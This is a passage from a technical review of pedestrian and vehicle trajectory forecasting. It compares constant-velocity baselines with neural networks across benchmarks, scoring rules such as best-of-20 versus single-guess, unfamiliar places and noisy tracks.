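This is strong evidence, because the architecture and the recordings stayed the same and only the presentation of the data changed. Constant velocity doesn't need this change, because rotating or shifting a track rotates or shifts its forecast by the same amount in any scene. A network has to learn this property from examples or have it built in.

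Becker and colleagues had recommended displacements for a related reason. Some TrajNet test tracks lie outside the coordinate range of the training data, where a network's output can be almost arbitrary, while walking speeds fall within a narrow range everywhere. Becker and colleagues also found that recurrent networks tend to overestimate slow speeds and sometimes predict movement for a person who is standing still. Constant velocity avoids the latter error because it forecasts no movement when the displacement is zero.

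However, the experiment also weakens the headline result. With rotations, RED came within 0.02 m of constant velocity in ADE and 0.03 m in FDE, and the feedforward network came within 0.03 m in ADE and 0.04 m in FDE. Much of the original gap was therefore due to a training fault with a known fix. Even with that fix, networks trained on thousands of examples only roughly matched a rule that uses two positions and requires no training.

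### Redundant history

The second explanation is that most of the history window contains nothing useful. Schöller and colleagues measured how strongly each past displacement influenced a trained network's forecast, using the gradient of the output with respect to each displacement. In the feedforward network, the latest displacement accounted for 68.2 per cent of the total influence and the one before it for 8.1 per cent. The five older ones accounted for between 3.8 and 6 per cent each, and their influence did not decline steadily with age. In RED, the latest displacement accounted for 80.3 per cent.

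Gradients show what a network responds to, which may differ from what would improve its predictions. Retraining both networks with shorter and shorter histories, from seven displacements down to one, was a more direct test, and it hardly changed the error. With only the latest displacement, the feedforward network's ADE fell from 0.42 m to 0.41 m, and RED's fell from 0.41 m to 0.40 m. These differences are too small to show that a shorter history is better, but they rule out a substantial benefit from the longer one for these two networks.

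When RED is given only one displacement, it has the same information as the constant-velocity model, and its ADE and FDE were both within about 1 cm of that model's. This would be expected if pedestrians' velocities change almost at random, because a well-trained network would then learn to predict a straight path. Becker and colleagues found that a straight line fits most of the TrajNet training tracks very well, explaining on average 89 per cent of the variation in one coordinate and 81 per cent in the other.

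Averaging over several past steps should at least reduce measurement noise, but the Hotel tracks seem to contain little noise that averaging could remove. Becker and colleagues estimated the noise by fitting a smooth curve to each track, and got standard deviations of 4.2 cm and 3.1 cm in the two coordinates for Hotel. If errors of this size were independent from one step to the next, they alone would put the constant-velocity forecast off by about 0.8 m after 12 steps. Its actual FDE on Hotel was 0.51 m, so the recorded positions must be smoother from step to step than the estimate suggests. A longer history could matter more on tracks from a robot's own sensors.

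### Neighbours

The third explanation concerns information about neighbours, which Social LSTM had introduced. Schöller and colleagues trained three versions of their two networks, all with displacements and rotations. One version received no information about neighbours, another received the past positions of the 12 nearest people, and the last received those people's true future positions over the whole forecast period, which no real predictor could have.

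| Neighbour information | Feedforward, ADE / FDE (m) | RED, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.86 |
| Past positions | 0.47 / 0.93 | 0.45 / 0.93 |
| True future positions | 0.44 / 0.86 | 0.44 / 0.90 |

Giving both networks other pedestrians' past positions made their predictions worse, and even giving them those pedestrians' actual future positions did not help. Schöller and colleagues concluded that interactions between pedestrians are either too complex for networks to predict or too weak to affect most paths.

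A third possibility is that the networks had too little data to learn from these inputs. The past positions of 12 neighbours add 192 numbers to the input, and their future positions add 288. With only four training scenes, a network can easily fit coincidences in such a large input, and the higher test errors suggest this happened. The experiment would be more convincing if the same networks had succeeded on data where neighbours clearly matter.

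*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) ran this kind of test on stronger models. It took trained networks designed to use neighbours, removed all neighbours from the input, and measured the change in best-of-N error. On ETH/UCY, Trajectron++'s ADE rose from 0.30 m to 0.31 m and its FDE from 0.51 m to 0.52 m. Neither error changed for Social-STGCNN. A random person added to the scene contributed about as much to the forecast as a real neighbour, which was almost nothing.

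On recordings of professional basketball, by contrast, removing the other players and the ball raised Trajectron++'s ADE by 36 per cent and its FDE by 69 per cent. The same architecture can therefore learn from neighbours when they matter enough. Makansi and colleagues acknowledge that neighbours may have an influence even when a model ignores them, because the model may have failed to learn it. But the contrast with basketball makes it likely that there is little to learn from neighbours in ETH/UCY, at least as measured by average error.

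The main evidence that neighbour information helps comes from SR-LSTM. Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own plain LSTM, using the same data preparation, and found that neighbour information reduced the ADE from 0.53 m to 0.45 m and the FDE from 1.16 m to 0.94 m. Averaging over everyone within 10 metres brought almost no improvement. The improvement required learned weights for each neighbour, together with gates that picked out relevant features. But the plain LSTM was a weak baseline, and even SR-LSTM's published error is higher than that of constant velocity. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting errors that a better single-person model would not have made.

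### When people do get in each other's way

Averages over a whole recording can hide effects that matter on only a few paths. If one path in ten involves avoiding someone, a model that improves those paths by 7 cm lowers the overall ADE by 0.7 cm, yet those paths may be the ones that matter for a robot in a corridor. The review *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023) also warns that a large share of non-interacting tracks can make an evaluation misleading.

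In *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020) built a benchmark called TrajNet++ to address this. They removed people who barely moved and set aside paths whose end point a Kalman filter could predict to within a threshold. From the rest, they mainly selected paths on which the pedestrian followed someone, avoided someone, walked in a group or had another person in front. Besides measuring ADE and FDE, they counted how often the main pedestrian's predicted path collided with the neighbours' predicted paths.

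Two of their baselines are older hand-written models of crowds. Social Force treats people as particles attracted to their goals and repelled by each other, while ORCA computes velocities that avoid collisions. The last two rows show LSTMs that use a grid of the neighbours around each person. One grid contains the neighbours' LSTM states, as in Social LSTM, and the other contains their relative velocities.

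| Model, one guess | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.87 | 1.69 | 16.2% |
| Social Force | 0.89 | 1.53 | 0% |
| ORCA | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0% |
| Plain LSTM | 0.60 | 1.30 | 13.6% |
| LSTM with neighbours' states | 0.53 | 1.14 | 6.7% |
| LSTM with neighbours' velocities | 0.56 | 1.22 | 5.4% |

The Kalman filter's error is large partly because the selection discarded the paths it predicted well, so its score is weak evidence of how simple extrapolation performs on pedestrians in general. Constant velocity was not tested. Comparing the LSTMs is more informative because the selection did not depend on their forecasts. Adding neighbour information cut the plain LSTM's ADE and FDE by up to 12 per cent and its predicted collisions by half or more.

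These gains are consistent with the null result of Schöller and colleagues, because the tracks and networks are different. Kothari and colleagues also tried joining the nearest neighbours' data into one input, as Schöller and colleagues had done, but with 4 neighbours instead of 12. In simulated crowds, where avoidance certainly affects the paths, this reduced the ADE from 0.32 m to 0.25 m and collisions from 19.0 to 1.3 per cent. On the real tracks, a version of this design produced more collisions with 8 neighbours than with 4, so using 12 may have contributed to the null result of Schöller and colleagues.

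A forecast with few collisions is not necessarily accurate. ORCA and Social Force never predict a collision, because their rules make people avoid one another, yet their paths are less accurate than the plain LSTM's. Kothari and colleagues therefore also checked whether the predicted path collided with the neighbours' true future paths. This happened in 14.8 per cent of scenes for the plain LSTM, and in 13.5 and 13.0 per cent for the two versions with neighbours. Those two versions had learned to forecast people avoiding one another, but they were only slightly better than the plain LSTM at predicting how the people in the recording would do so.

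## Do newer pedestrian models win when only one guess counts?

Published errors on ETH/UCY kept falling after 2019. *Learning Velocity and Acceleration* (2025), for example, lists Trajectron++ with an ADE of 0.19 m and an FDE of 0.41 m, about half the errors that Schöller and colleagues measured for constant velocity. But such scores usually count only the best of 20 guesses, which *MGTraj* (2025) describes as the common setting. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) tested five well-known networks with one guess each, and none beat constant velocity.

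### How twenty guesses lower the error

Suppose a pedestrian's sideways position after 4.8 seconds is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 m of a straight path, and nothing in the data allows a better forecast. The table gives the expected sideways error for four ways of using this knowledge.

| Forecast | Expected error (m) |
|---|---|
| One guess, straight ahead | 0.50 |
| One guess, drawn at random from the range | 0.67 |
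| Best of 20 random guesses | 0.05 |
| Best of 20 evenly spaced guesses | 0.025 |

When positions lie along a line, the closest of 20 random guesses has a tenth of the error of the best single guess, even though the guesses reflect no better idea of where the pedestrian will go. The gain is smaller for positions on the ground, because 20 points cover an area less densely than a line.

A constant-velocity forecast gains nothing from extra guesses, because they would all be the same line. *FlowATC* (2026), a study of aircraft trajectories, notes that constant velocity's best-of-K error is the same for every K. Comparing a network's best of 20 guesses with that one line therefore tests the number of guesses as much as the models. A fair comparison gives both models one guess or both 20. Schöller and colleagues gave constant velocity multiple guesses by adding random turns.

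Some networks, such as Social GAN, are also trained on the closest of their guesses. Thiede and Brahma (2019) proved in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that a network trained this way learns approximately the square root of the true probability density. Suppose 90 per cent of people go left at a fork and 10 per cent go right, and the two branches are equally wide. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so 25 per cent of the network's guesses would go right. If people's real positions followed a bell curve, the network's guesses would be spread 41 per cent wider. The extra width makes it more likely that one of 20 guesses lands near the truth, but it makes a typical guess worse.

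Extra guesses help little when a model's forecasts are similar to one another. In *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sukup, Bighashdel and Jancura (2026) retrained STGAT, a network that combines LSTMs with attention between pedestrians. They used squared error as the training loss and added random noise to vary the forecasts. Taking the best of 20 forecasts lowered STGAT's ADE only from 0.58 m to 0.53 m.

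### Five networks, one guess each

Uhlemann and colleagues tested the recurrent models Social GAN and Trajectron++; AgentFormer, a transformer; Y-Net, which also reads a map of obstacles; and Social-Implicit, a small network without recurrence. They used the usual ETH/UCY setting and the data splits that came with Social GAN. Because most of the forecasts involve chance, they ran each test five times and averaged the errors.

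| Model | Scoring | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | Best of 20 | 0.233 | 0.393 |
| Trajectron++ | Best of 20 | 0.271 | 0.494 |
| Constant velocity | One guess | 0.520 | 1.141 |
| Trajectron++ | One guess | 0.555 | 1.162 |

With 20 guesses, AgentFormer's ADE was less than half that of constant velocity. With one guess, it ranked ahead of only Y-Net among the five networks, and every network's FDE was above 1 m. Trajectron++ came closest to constant velocity, trailing by 3.5 cm in ADE and 2.1 cm in FDE. That gap is too small to show that Trajectron++ is the worse forecaster, but the large lead it had with 20 guesses was gone.

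Two of the networks were tested at a disadvantage. Uhlemann and colleagues could not reproduce Y-Net's published results, even after tuning its settings. They also tested AgentFormer without the technique it normally uses to spread out its guesses, because that technique does not work with a single guess.

The results also depend on how each model's single guess is chosen. Some of the networks drew a path at random. If the true end points follow a bell-shaped distribution and a model predicts that distribution perfectly, a random draw from it has an expected error 41 per cent larger than its centre does. A model could therefore predict the range of likely paths better than constant velocity does and still lose to it on this test. Trajectron++ is the best evidence against this explanation, because it can return its most likely path and still did not win.

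Uhlemann and colleagues attribute most of the performance differences to people standing still. All five networks tended to predict that someone who had not moved would start moving, in a more or less arbitrary direction. Constant velocity predicts that the person will stay in place, which is correct until they move. The researchers suspect that the training data contain too few standing people. They illustrate the fault with selected examples but do not report errors separately for standing and walking people, so it is unclear how much of the difference the fault explains. If it explains as much as they believe, a rule that keeps motionless people in place could remove much of the networks' deficit.

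In the example Uhlemann and colleagues examined, none of the methods anticipated a change between standing and walking. Constant velocity has no advantage in this situation, and a network with information about the surroundings might do better. The researchers suggest a hybrid in which a network detects standing people and changes of state, while constant velocity handles ordinary walking.

They also cut the history from eight time steps to two or one. For Trajectron++ and Social GAN, going from one step to two changed the ADE by less than 1 cm, and the full history improved Trajectron++ by as little as 0.4 cm. A single step was enough for these networks because it came with the person's velocity. Social-Implicit's ADE fell from 1.11 m to 0.745 m with a second step. AgentFormer and Y-Net did far worse with one step, with ADEs of 1.94 m and 3.76 m, which the researchers attribute to the missing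 direction of movement.

This is weaker evidence about the value of history than the retraining experiment of Schöller and colleagues, because Uhlemann and colleagues did not retrain the networks and mostly filled the missing steps with zeros, which the networks had not learned to handle. The test shows how much the trained networks rely on older steps, which is very little in Trajectron++. In *Motion Prediction*, an interview published by their Munich robotics institute, MIRMI, the researchers say the last second is crucial for predicting pedestrians. They add that ETH/UCY shows only people on sidewalks, which makes it hard to generalise to streets with traffic.

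The models differ much more in speed than in accuracy. On the same graphics processor, constant velocity took a median of 0.15 ms to forecast everyone in a scene. Social-Implicit took 1.69 ms, Social GAN 4.02 ms, AgentFormer 49 ms, Y-Net 82 ms and Trajectron++ 131 ms. A robot that updates its forecasts every 0.4 seconds would spend about a third of that time running Trajectron++. Trajectron++'s run time also varied by almost 200 ms between the 10th and 90th percentile of scenes, which makes it harder to fit into a fixed schedule.

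### Averaging over all twenty guesses

A test can average the error over all 20 guesses instead of requiring a single guess. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) does this for cars, because nobody can tell which path is closest until the future is known. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) rescored three pedestrian forecasting networks this way in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*. On the ETH scene, SingularTrajectory's ADE rose from 0.35 m to 1.47 m and its FDE from 0.42 m to 2.78 m. The table averages their results over the five scenes.

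| Model | Best of 20, ADE / FDE (m) | Mean of 20, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| SingularTrajectory | 0.21 / 0.32 | 1.10 / 2.25 |
| Flow-Chain | 0.29 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 1.46 |
| Social-Implicit | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 1.53 |
| Method of Yin and colleagues | not reported | 0.40 / 0.71 |

SingularTrajectory had the lowest error under one rule and the highest under the other. On average, its guesses were at least twice as far off as a constant-velocity forecast, whichever published constant-velocity score is used. The guesses must be scattered much more widely than the paths people take.

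The other two networks, Flow-Chain and Social-Implicit, come out better than the table suggests. Averaging the error over the guesses gives the same penalty as drawing one guess at random, so even a perfect bell-shaped spread again raises the error by 41 per cent. Their error of 0.74 m is 1.4 times the 0.52 m that Uhlemann and colleagues measured for constant velocity. If the test data are comparable, a well-chosen spread of guesses around the constant-velocity path would score roughly the same as the two networks. These results therefore do not show that the networks model pedestrian motion less well than constant velocity does.

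Yin and colleagues' own method assumes that each person is heading for one of several possible goals and updates the probability of each goal at every step. It is given a map of obstacles and the person's complete track, while the usual setting allows only eight positions. Its scores vary by only about 1 cm between runs. Yin and colleagues describe using the mean of the sampled paths when a single forecast is needed. If they scored that mean, their method's scores did not include the penalty that the networks' scores did. They did not include constant velocity as a baseline.

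### Why constant velocity scores 0.39 m in one study and 0.52 m in another

Schöller and colleagues reported the 0.39 m, and Uhlemann and colleagues reported the 0.52 m. The rule has nothing to train or tune, so their test data must differ.

Schöller and colleagues kept incomplete tracks in their test set, which probably explains part of the gap. Sliding their window along a track of 26 positions yields seven complete stretches and up to ten incomplete ones. If the error grows in proportion to the horizon, that mixture has an ADE about 25 per cent lower than complete stretches alone, which would account for the whole difference between 0.52 m and 0.39 m. The effect would be smaller for longer tracks because a larger share of their stretches are complete.

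The sped-up video of the ETH scene could also matter. *How many Observations are Enough?* (2022) confirms that people move faster in the uncorrected data than in the other scenes, and Uhlemann and colleagues used splits from Social GAN, which lack the correction. Schöller and colleagues give a step length of 0.4 seconds but not the number of video frames per step.

The ETH scene makes up a fifth of the average, so it could explain the whole gap only if its constant-velocity ADE were about 1.23 m in the study by Uhlemann and colleagues, compared with 0.58 m in the earlier one. That is possible, since *Multi-modal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving with Semantic Map and Dynamic Graph* (2021) lists an ADE of 1.33 m on ETH for Social GAN's linear baseline, which fits a straight line to each person's history. But correcting the frame rate lowered the ADE of Zhang and colleagues' plain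 LSTM on ETH only from 1.00 m to 0.84 m, so the frame rate may explain just a small part of the gap.

Even the number of pedestrians varies between studies. Schöller and colleagues count 1,950, and Zhang and colleagues count 1,536. *From Recognition to Prediction* (2020) used a smaller test set for one scene because a video was no longer available. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) trains on 70 per cent of each scene and tests on the rest, so its networks are not tested on unfamiliar places.

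Comparisons within a study are still valid if all its models were tested on the same tracks. They are much weaker across studies, because changing the test data can shift the same rule's error by 13 cm, nearly four times the gap between constant velocity and Trajectron++.

### Single-guess results from 2026

*Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* reports the lowest recent single-guess errors, an ADE of 0.29 m and an FDE of 0.51 m. Mamba is a recurrent design that updates its memory differently depending on the input, and the bidirectional version reads the observed track both forwards and backwards. If the scores are right, this model clearly beats constant velocity, with a lower ADE in all five scenes than Schöller and colleagues found for that baseline.

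Its comparison table does not establish this, because it has no constant-velocity row and mixes single-guess and best-of-N scores while labelling them all as one prediction per person. The scores listed for Social GAN, like those for Social-STGCNN, are best-of-N. The table lists STGAT's errors as 0.40 m and 0.77 m, well below the 0.58 m and 1.18 m that Sukup and colleagues got from one guess, though differences in data or training could explain that gap. SR-LSTM's errors do come from single guesses. Including best-of-20 scores favours the older networks, so it cannot explain the new model's lead over them.

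It is also unclear whether the model's own score comes from a single guess. According to the text, the model makes one prediction, and the network as described has no random component. But the caption of a figure with ETH/UCY examples refers to a "best prediction" among a spread of sampled ones. The model's ratio of FDE to ADE is 1.8, compared with about 2.1 for constant velocity, SR-LSTM and Trajectron++ with one guess. Best-of-20 scores often have a lower ratio, such as 1.7 for AgentFormer. But the goal-based method of Yin and colleagues also has a lower ratio, so this is only a hint that the score comes from more than one guess.

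A stronger reason for caution is that the model uses only the person's own eight positions. The best networks that Schöller and colleagues trained on this input had an FDE of about 0.86 m and hardly used the older positions. An FDE of 0.51 m would mean that those positions contain much information that earlier networks did not use. Running constant velocity and the new model on the same tracks would be an easy way to check.

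The retrained STGAT had lower single-guess errors than Social GAN's straight-line baseline on four of the five scenes. On the fifth, Hotel, its errors were 0.61 m and 1.19 m, compared with 0.39 m and 0.72 m for the baseline. Sukup and colleagues report that training STGAT by reinforcement learning, with the distance to the real path as the penalty, improved on ordinary training in every scene.

Best-of-20 scoring is still common. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) acknowledges that this scoring favours models with several distinct guesses, but keeps it because it is the established protocol, and leaves likelihood scores for future work.

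### When a planner needs more than one future

A single forecast leaves out information that a robot may need. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will step into the robot's path, a forecast of the most likely path will show them walking past, but the robot should probably slow down. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, make the same argument about road traffic, where a driver may turn or go straight on.

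But to plan, the robot needs the probability of each path, which best-of-N scoring does not test. Negative log-likelihood tests it by scoring each forecast as −log p, where p is the probability (or, for continuous positions, the probability density) that the model gave to what happened. The table gives the expected loss, using natural logarithms, for four models at the fork where 90 per cent of people go left.

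| Predicted chance of left / right | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.33 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.40 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.47 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 |

Predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest loss, and predictions that are too confident or too spread out raise it. With best-of-two scoring, all four models would tie if each submitted one path per branch.

*Social-Implicit* (2022), the paper behind the network of that name, proposes a pair of scores instead. The average Mahalanobis distance measures how far the truth lies from the predicted distribution, in units of the distribution's own spread. A model can make this distance small by predicting an enormous spread, as *FollowMe* (2023) points out, so the second score measures the spread in its widest direction. For a bell-shaped forecast of a position on the ground, the log-likelihood already combines distance and spread:

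−log p = ½·d² + ½·log(det Σ) + log(2π)

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance, and det Σ, the determinant of the covariance matrix, grows with the area over which the forecast spreads. Constant velocity can be included in this comparison too if we add a bell-shaped spread around its straight-line forecast, with the width at each step estimated from the training scenes.

Likelihood is awkward for networks that only produce sample paths, because it requires estimating a density from the samples. The energy score avoids this. It is the average distance between the guesses and the truth, minus half the average distance between pairs of guesses. For a single line, nothing is subtracted, so the score is the ordinary error. In the example of the sideways position, the straight-ahead guess scores 0.50 m, while a large set of guesses drawn from the true range scores 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.33 m. The set of guesses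 now beats the single line, as it should, but by a third instead of a factor of ten.

Knoche and colleagues show how a model can learn a distribution and still compete when scored in other ways. On two large traffic benchmarks, models usually predict six paths per vehicle or pedestrian. Argoverse 2 mainly rewards having a path that ends very close to the actual endpoint, which favours clustering the guesses where that endpoint is most likely. Waymo's benchmark rewards covering many different outcomes. Researchers often tune models to one of these scores at the expense of the other.

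Instead, Knoche and colleagues trained a network to maximize likelihood and chose the six paths afterwards, separately for each score. For the distance score, they drew many end points from the predicted distribution, then moved six points to minimize the average distance from each drawn end point to the nearest of the six. They got the best results to date on every Waymo benchmark score with a single trained network.

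The same procedure can choose one end point instead of six, by finding the point with the smallest expected error under the model's own forecast. In a single-guess test against constant velocity, this would be a fairer choice than a random draw because it removes the penalty for spread. The test would then measure only whether the network predicts where people will go better than constant velocity does.

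## Do learned predictors hold up in unfamiliar places and on noisy tracks?

When a predictor moves from a benchmark to a vehicle or robot, the streets, walking speeds and local habits differ from those in its training data. The tracks also come from software instead of human annotators. A detector finds people in each camera image or laser (lidar) scan, and a tracker links the detections over time. Positions jitter, people disappear behind parked cars, and the tracker sometimes confuses two pedestrians. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) warns that benchmarks with curated tracks may therefore overstate how well predictors work in practice.

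### Four networks in Tartu

Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, tested predictors in an unfamiliar place and on noisy tracks at the same time. They kept 18 of more than 3,400 sensor recordings from a self-driving test car in Tartu, Estonia. The 18 came from the city centre, showed more than five pedestrians at once, and contained 4 hours and 15 minutes of lidar data. The researchers replayed the data through the car's driving software, which detected and tracked the pedestrians. Every 0.4 seconds, each predictor received updated tracks and had to finish the usual 12-step forecast on a laptop before the next update.

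PECNet and MUSE-VAE had been trained on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows a university campus from above, and SGNet and GATraj on ETH/UCY. Zabolotnii and colleagues did not retrain the four networks because they considered the tracker's output too error-prone for training. The table gives errors in metres, averaged over all forecasts for each pedestrian, then over pedestrians and recordings.

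| Model | ADE, one guess | FDE, one guess | ADE, best of 5 | ADE, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.605 | 2.970 | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.749 | 3.276 | 1.637 | 1.564 |
| SGNet | 1.845 | 3.476 | 1.390 | 1.297 |
| GATraj | 1.871 | 3.589 | 1.133 | 0.918 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.587 | 5.212 | 1.909 | too slow |

With one guess each, constant velocity beat all four networks. Its lead over PECNet was only 14 cm, but chance variation between replays is unlikely to explain it. Across 20 replays of one recording, the errors had a standard deviation of about 5 cm, and the table averages over 18 recordings.

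GATraj and MUSE-VAE assign probabilities to their paths and were scored on the most likely one, which avoided the penalty for a random draw. PECNet and SGNet were scored on a path drawn at random. This probably mattered little for PECNet, because its paths were close together and the best of ten was only 11 per cent better than a single draw. GATraj's paths varied far more. It ranked third among the networks when scored on one path and first when scored on the best of ten, where its ADE was 43 per cent below that of the constant-velocity baseline's single path.

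The constant-velocity forecast's error was three times the 0.52 m that Uhlemann and colleagues measured on ETH/UCY. Noise is a likely cause, since 5 cm of independent position noise alone can shift this forecast by almost a metre. The "true" paths apparently came from the same tracker, so their noise adds error that no predictor can remove.

Older positions also mattered more than they did on the benchmark. With five guesses, cutting the history from eight positions to two raised PECNet's ADE from 1.64 m to 2.04 m and GATraj's from 1.13 m to 1.28 m. The networks may have used the older positions to average out noise, or they may have handled an unfamiliar, shorter input badly. This drop in accuracy matters on the road because the car often detected people only when they were already close, so a predictor may have only a short history to use.

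### New places with cleaner tracks

In Tartu, the place, the sensor and the noise all changed together. *ACME* (2026), a dataset of annotated tracks from several cultures, comes closer to isolating the effect of place. For six predictors trained on ETH/UCY, ADE was about 0.1 m higher and FDE 0.15 m higher on the new data. The errors were even larger for people moving faster than 0.5 m/s. But the increase alone doesn't show that the predictors failed to transfer, because the new paths may be harder for any method.

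The experiments in *TrajEvo* include simple rules on both the old and the new data. In this method, a language model writes prediction rules as short Python programs, starting from constant velocity. The system scores the programs on training tracks, and the language model combines good ones and modifies the best. The language model also receives a count of how often each of a program's 20 guesses was the closest to the actual track. One run of this search takes about five minutes and costs about $0.05. The finished rule runs without the language model.

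The *TrajEvo* rule for one ETH/UCY scene is still mostly constant velocity. For 14 of its 20 guesses, it averages up to five recent displacements, weighting later ones more, and adds small random turns and noise. For three others, it turns the latest velocity by larger angles. For two, it pushes people apart when they come close, and for the last, it gradually slows the person down.

The researchers tested transfer by applying rules and networks developed on ETH/UCY to the Stanford drone data. Every method in the table predicted 20 possible paths except Social Force and plain constant velocity, which predict only one.

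| Method | ETH/UCY, ADE / FDE (m) | Stanford, ADE / FDE (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Social Force | 1.06 / 1.90 | 33.64 / 60.63 |
| Constant velocity | 0.52 / 1.15 | 18.82 / 37.95 |
| Constant velocity, random turns | 0.47 / 1.02 | 16.28 / 31.84 |
| TrajEvo | 0.35 / 0.70 | 12.59 / 23.99 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.31 / 0.52 | 46.84 / 70.71 |
| EigenTrajectory | 0.21 / 0.34 | 14.55 / 25.71 |
| MoFlow | 0.20 / 0.32 | 17.14 / 28.56 |

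On ETH/UCY, the three networks beat TrajEvo. On the Stanford data, TrajEvo had the lowest error, 13 per cent below EigenTrajectory in ADE and 7 per cent below it in FDE. The paper's claim that TrajEvo improves on other methods by over 20 per cent therefore does not hold against EigenTrajectory, the best network on that data.

The fairest simple baseline is constant velocity with random turns, which also gets 20 guesses. EigenTrajectory's ADE was 55 per cent below this baseline's on ETH/UCY but only 11 per cent below it on the Stanford data. MoFlow's ADE was 57 per cent below the baseline's on ETH/UCY but 5 per cent above it on the Stanford data, though its FDE was still lower than the baseline's. TrajEvo's advantage hardly changed, at 26 per cent on ETH/UCY and 23 per cent on the Stanford data. Trajectron++ did so badly on the Stanford data that unfamiliar walking habits may not be the only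 cause. Perhaps the change of scale from metres to pixels also affected it.

All of these scores reward varied guesses, so they don't show which method would make the best single forecast in a new place.

### Vehicles and a switch between models

Networks that predict vehicle motion can fail more severely. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer called MTR on Waymo's large driving dataset and tested it on Argoverse's, and vice versa. MTR made six guesses per vehicle, compared with one for the constant-velocity baseline.

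They also built a switch between MTR and constant velocity. A second network scores each forecast, and the system uses the one with the higher score. This network learns from pairs of forecasts, one from each model, labelled by which was closer to the true path. Because the scoring network trains alongside MTR, its examples include MTR's poor early forecasts, which resemble the mistakes MTR might make on unfamiliar roads.

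| Method | Tested on Argoverse, ADE / FDE (m) | Tested on Waymo, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| MTR, trained on the same dataset | 0.41 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 1.53 |
| MTR, trained on the other dataset | 6.85 / 12.88 | 5.03 / 9.79 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 / 8.04 | 6.57 / 16.64 |
| Switch, trained on the other dataset | 3.05 / 7.14 | 4.41 / 8.38 |

MTR's error on Argoverse was 17 times higher after training on Waymo than after training on Argoverse itself, even though the input format was the same. Constant velocity had less than half that error despite having only one guess. In the other direction, MTR still beat constant velocity. (The paper's text has the two directions the wrong way round.)

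The switch had a lower error than either of its components in both directions. Its ADE was 7 per cent lower than the better component's on Argoverse and 12 per cent lower on Waymo. But it could only choose between two existing forecasts, and its errors were still about six to seven times those of MTR trained on the matching dataset. When the test data came from the training dataset, switching made the forecasts slightly worse. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler switch that used constant velocity whenever three copies of MTR disagreed strongly. Its error lay between those of MTR and constant velocity, so disagreement was a poor guide to which forecast to trust.

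Isele, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Lane Keeping*, reported another win for simple rules, on a much smaller test. They used the first 100 seconds of each of two recordings of one intersection from CitySim, a collection of vehicle tracks filmed by drones. Their rule combines two forecasts at every step:

next position = (1 − K) · straight ahead + K · along the lane

Both forecasts keep the current speed. K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the lane forecast is considered more reliable. Because the rule repeats this at each step, the predicted path gradually bends from the car's current heading towards the lane.

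Over six seconds, this rule had ADEs of 2.26 m and 2.33 m on the two recordings. Constant velocity had 2.98 m and 2.60 m, and GATraj, the only network in the test, had 6.15 m and 4.78 m. Isele and colleagues do not say whether this copy of GATraj was trained on pedestrian or vehicle data. If it was trained on pedestrian data, large errors on cars would be expected.

Constant velocity was also less reliable than these averages suggest. When the researchers left out forecasts from each vehicle's first two seconds in view, constant velocity's ADEs rose to 8.30 m and 9.54 m, while the lane rule's were 3.89 m and 6.30 m. They suspect the omitted forecasts were easy because the vehicles were still approaching the intersection on a straight road. This harder test did not include GATraj.

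### Learning to use imperfect tracks

Short gaps in a track are easier to deal with than wrong positions. *ADPerf* (2025) found that dropped detection frames barely changed Trajectron++'s forecasts, though its tests never removed more than two frames in a row, or a fifth of a second at ten frames a second.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on three pedestrian networks, VISTA, MART and SingularTrajectory. The study used two surveillance datasets, Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT, with the first 80 per cent of each video for training and the rest for testing, so the place stayed the same and only track quality changed. It also tested on ETH/UCY with tracks derived from a detector.

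One remedy was to smooth the tracks with a Kalman filter before giving them to a network trained on clean data. Another was to train on the output of the tracker used in the test. A further option was to add simulated errors to clean training tracks. Real tracking errors tend to persist from one step to the next, so the simulated error n followed

n(t+1) = n(t) − θ·n(t)·Δt + σ·√Δt·ξ(t)

Here ξ is fresh random noise, σ sets the noise's size and is based on measured tracker errors, and θ pulls the error slowly back towards zero. The most elaborate method added a "teacher", a network that receives the clean track during training. The network being trained receives the noisy track and learns to match both the true future and the teacher's average forecast.

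The table gives best-of-20 ADEs in metres on the noisy test tracks, averaged over the three networks.

| Method | Oxford Town Centre | VIRAT | ETH/UCY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training tracks | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Clean training tracks, Kalman filter at test | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Training on tracker output | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Simulated noise | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Simulated noise and teacher | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

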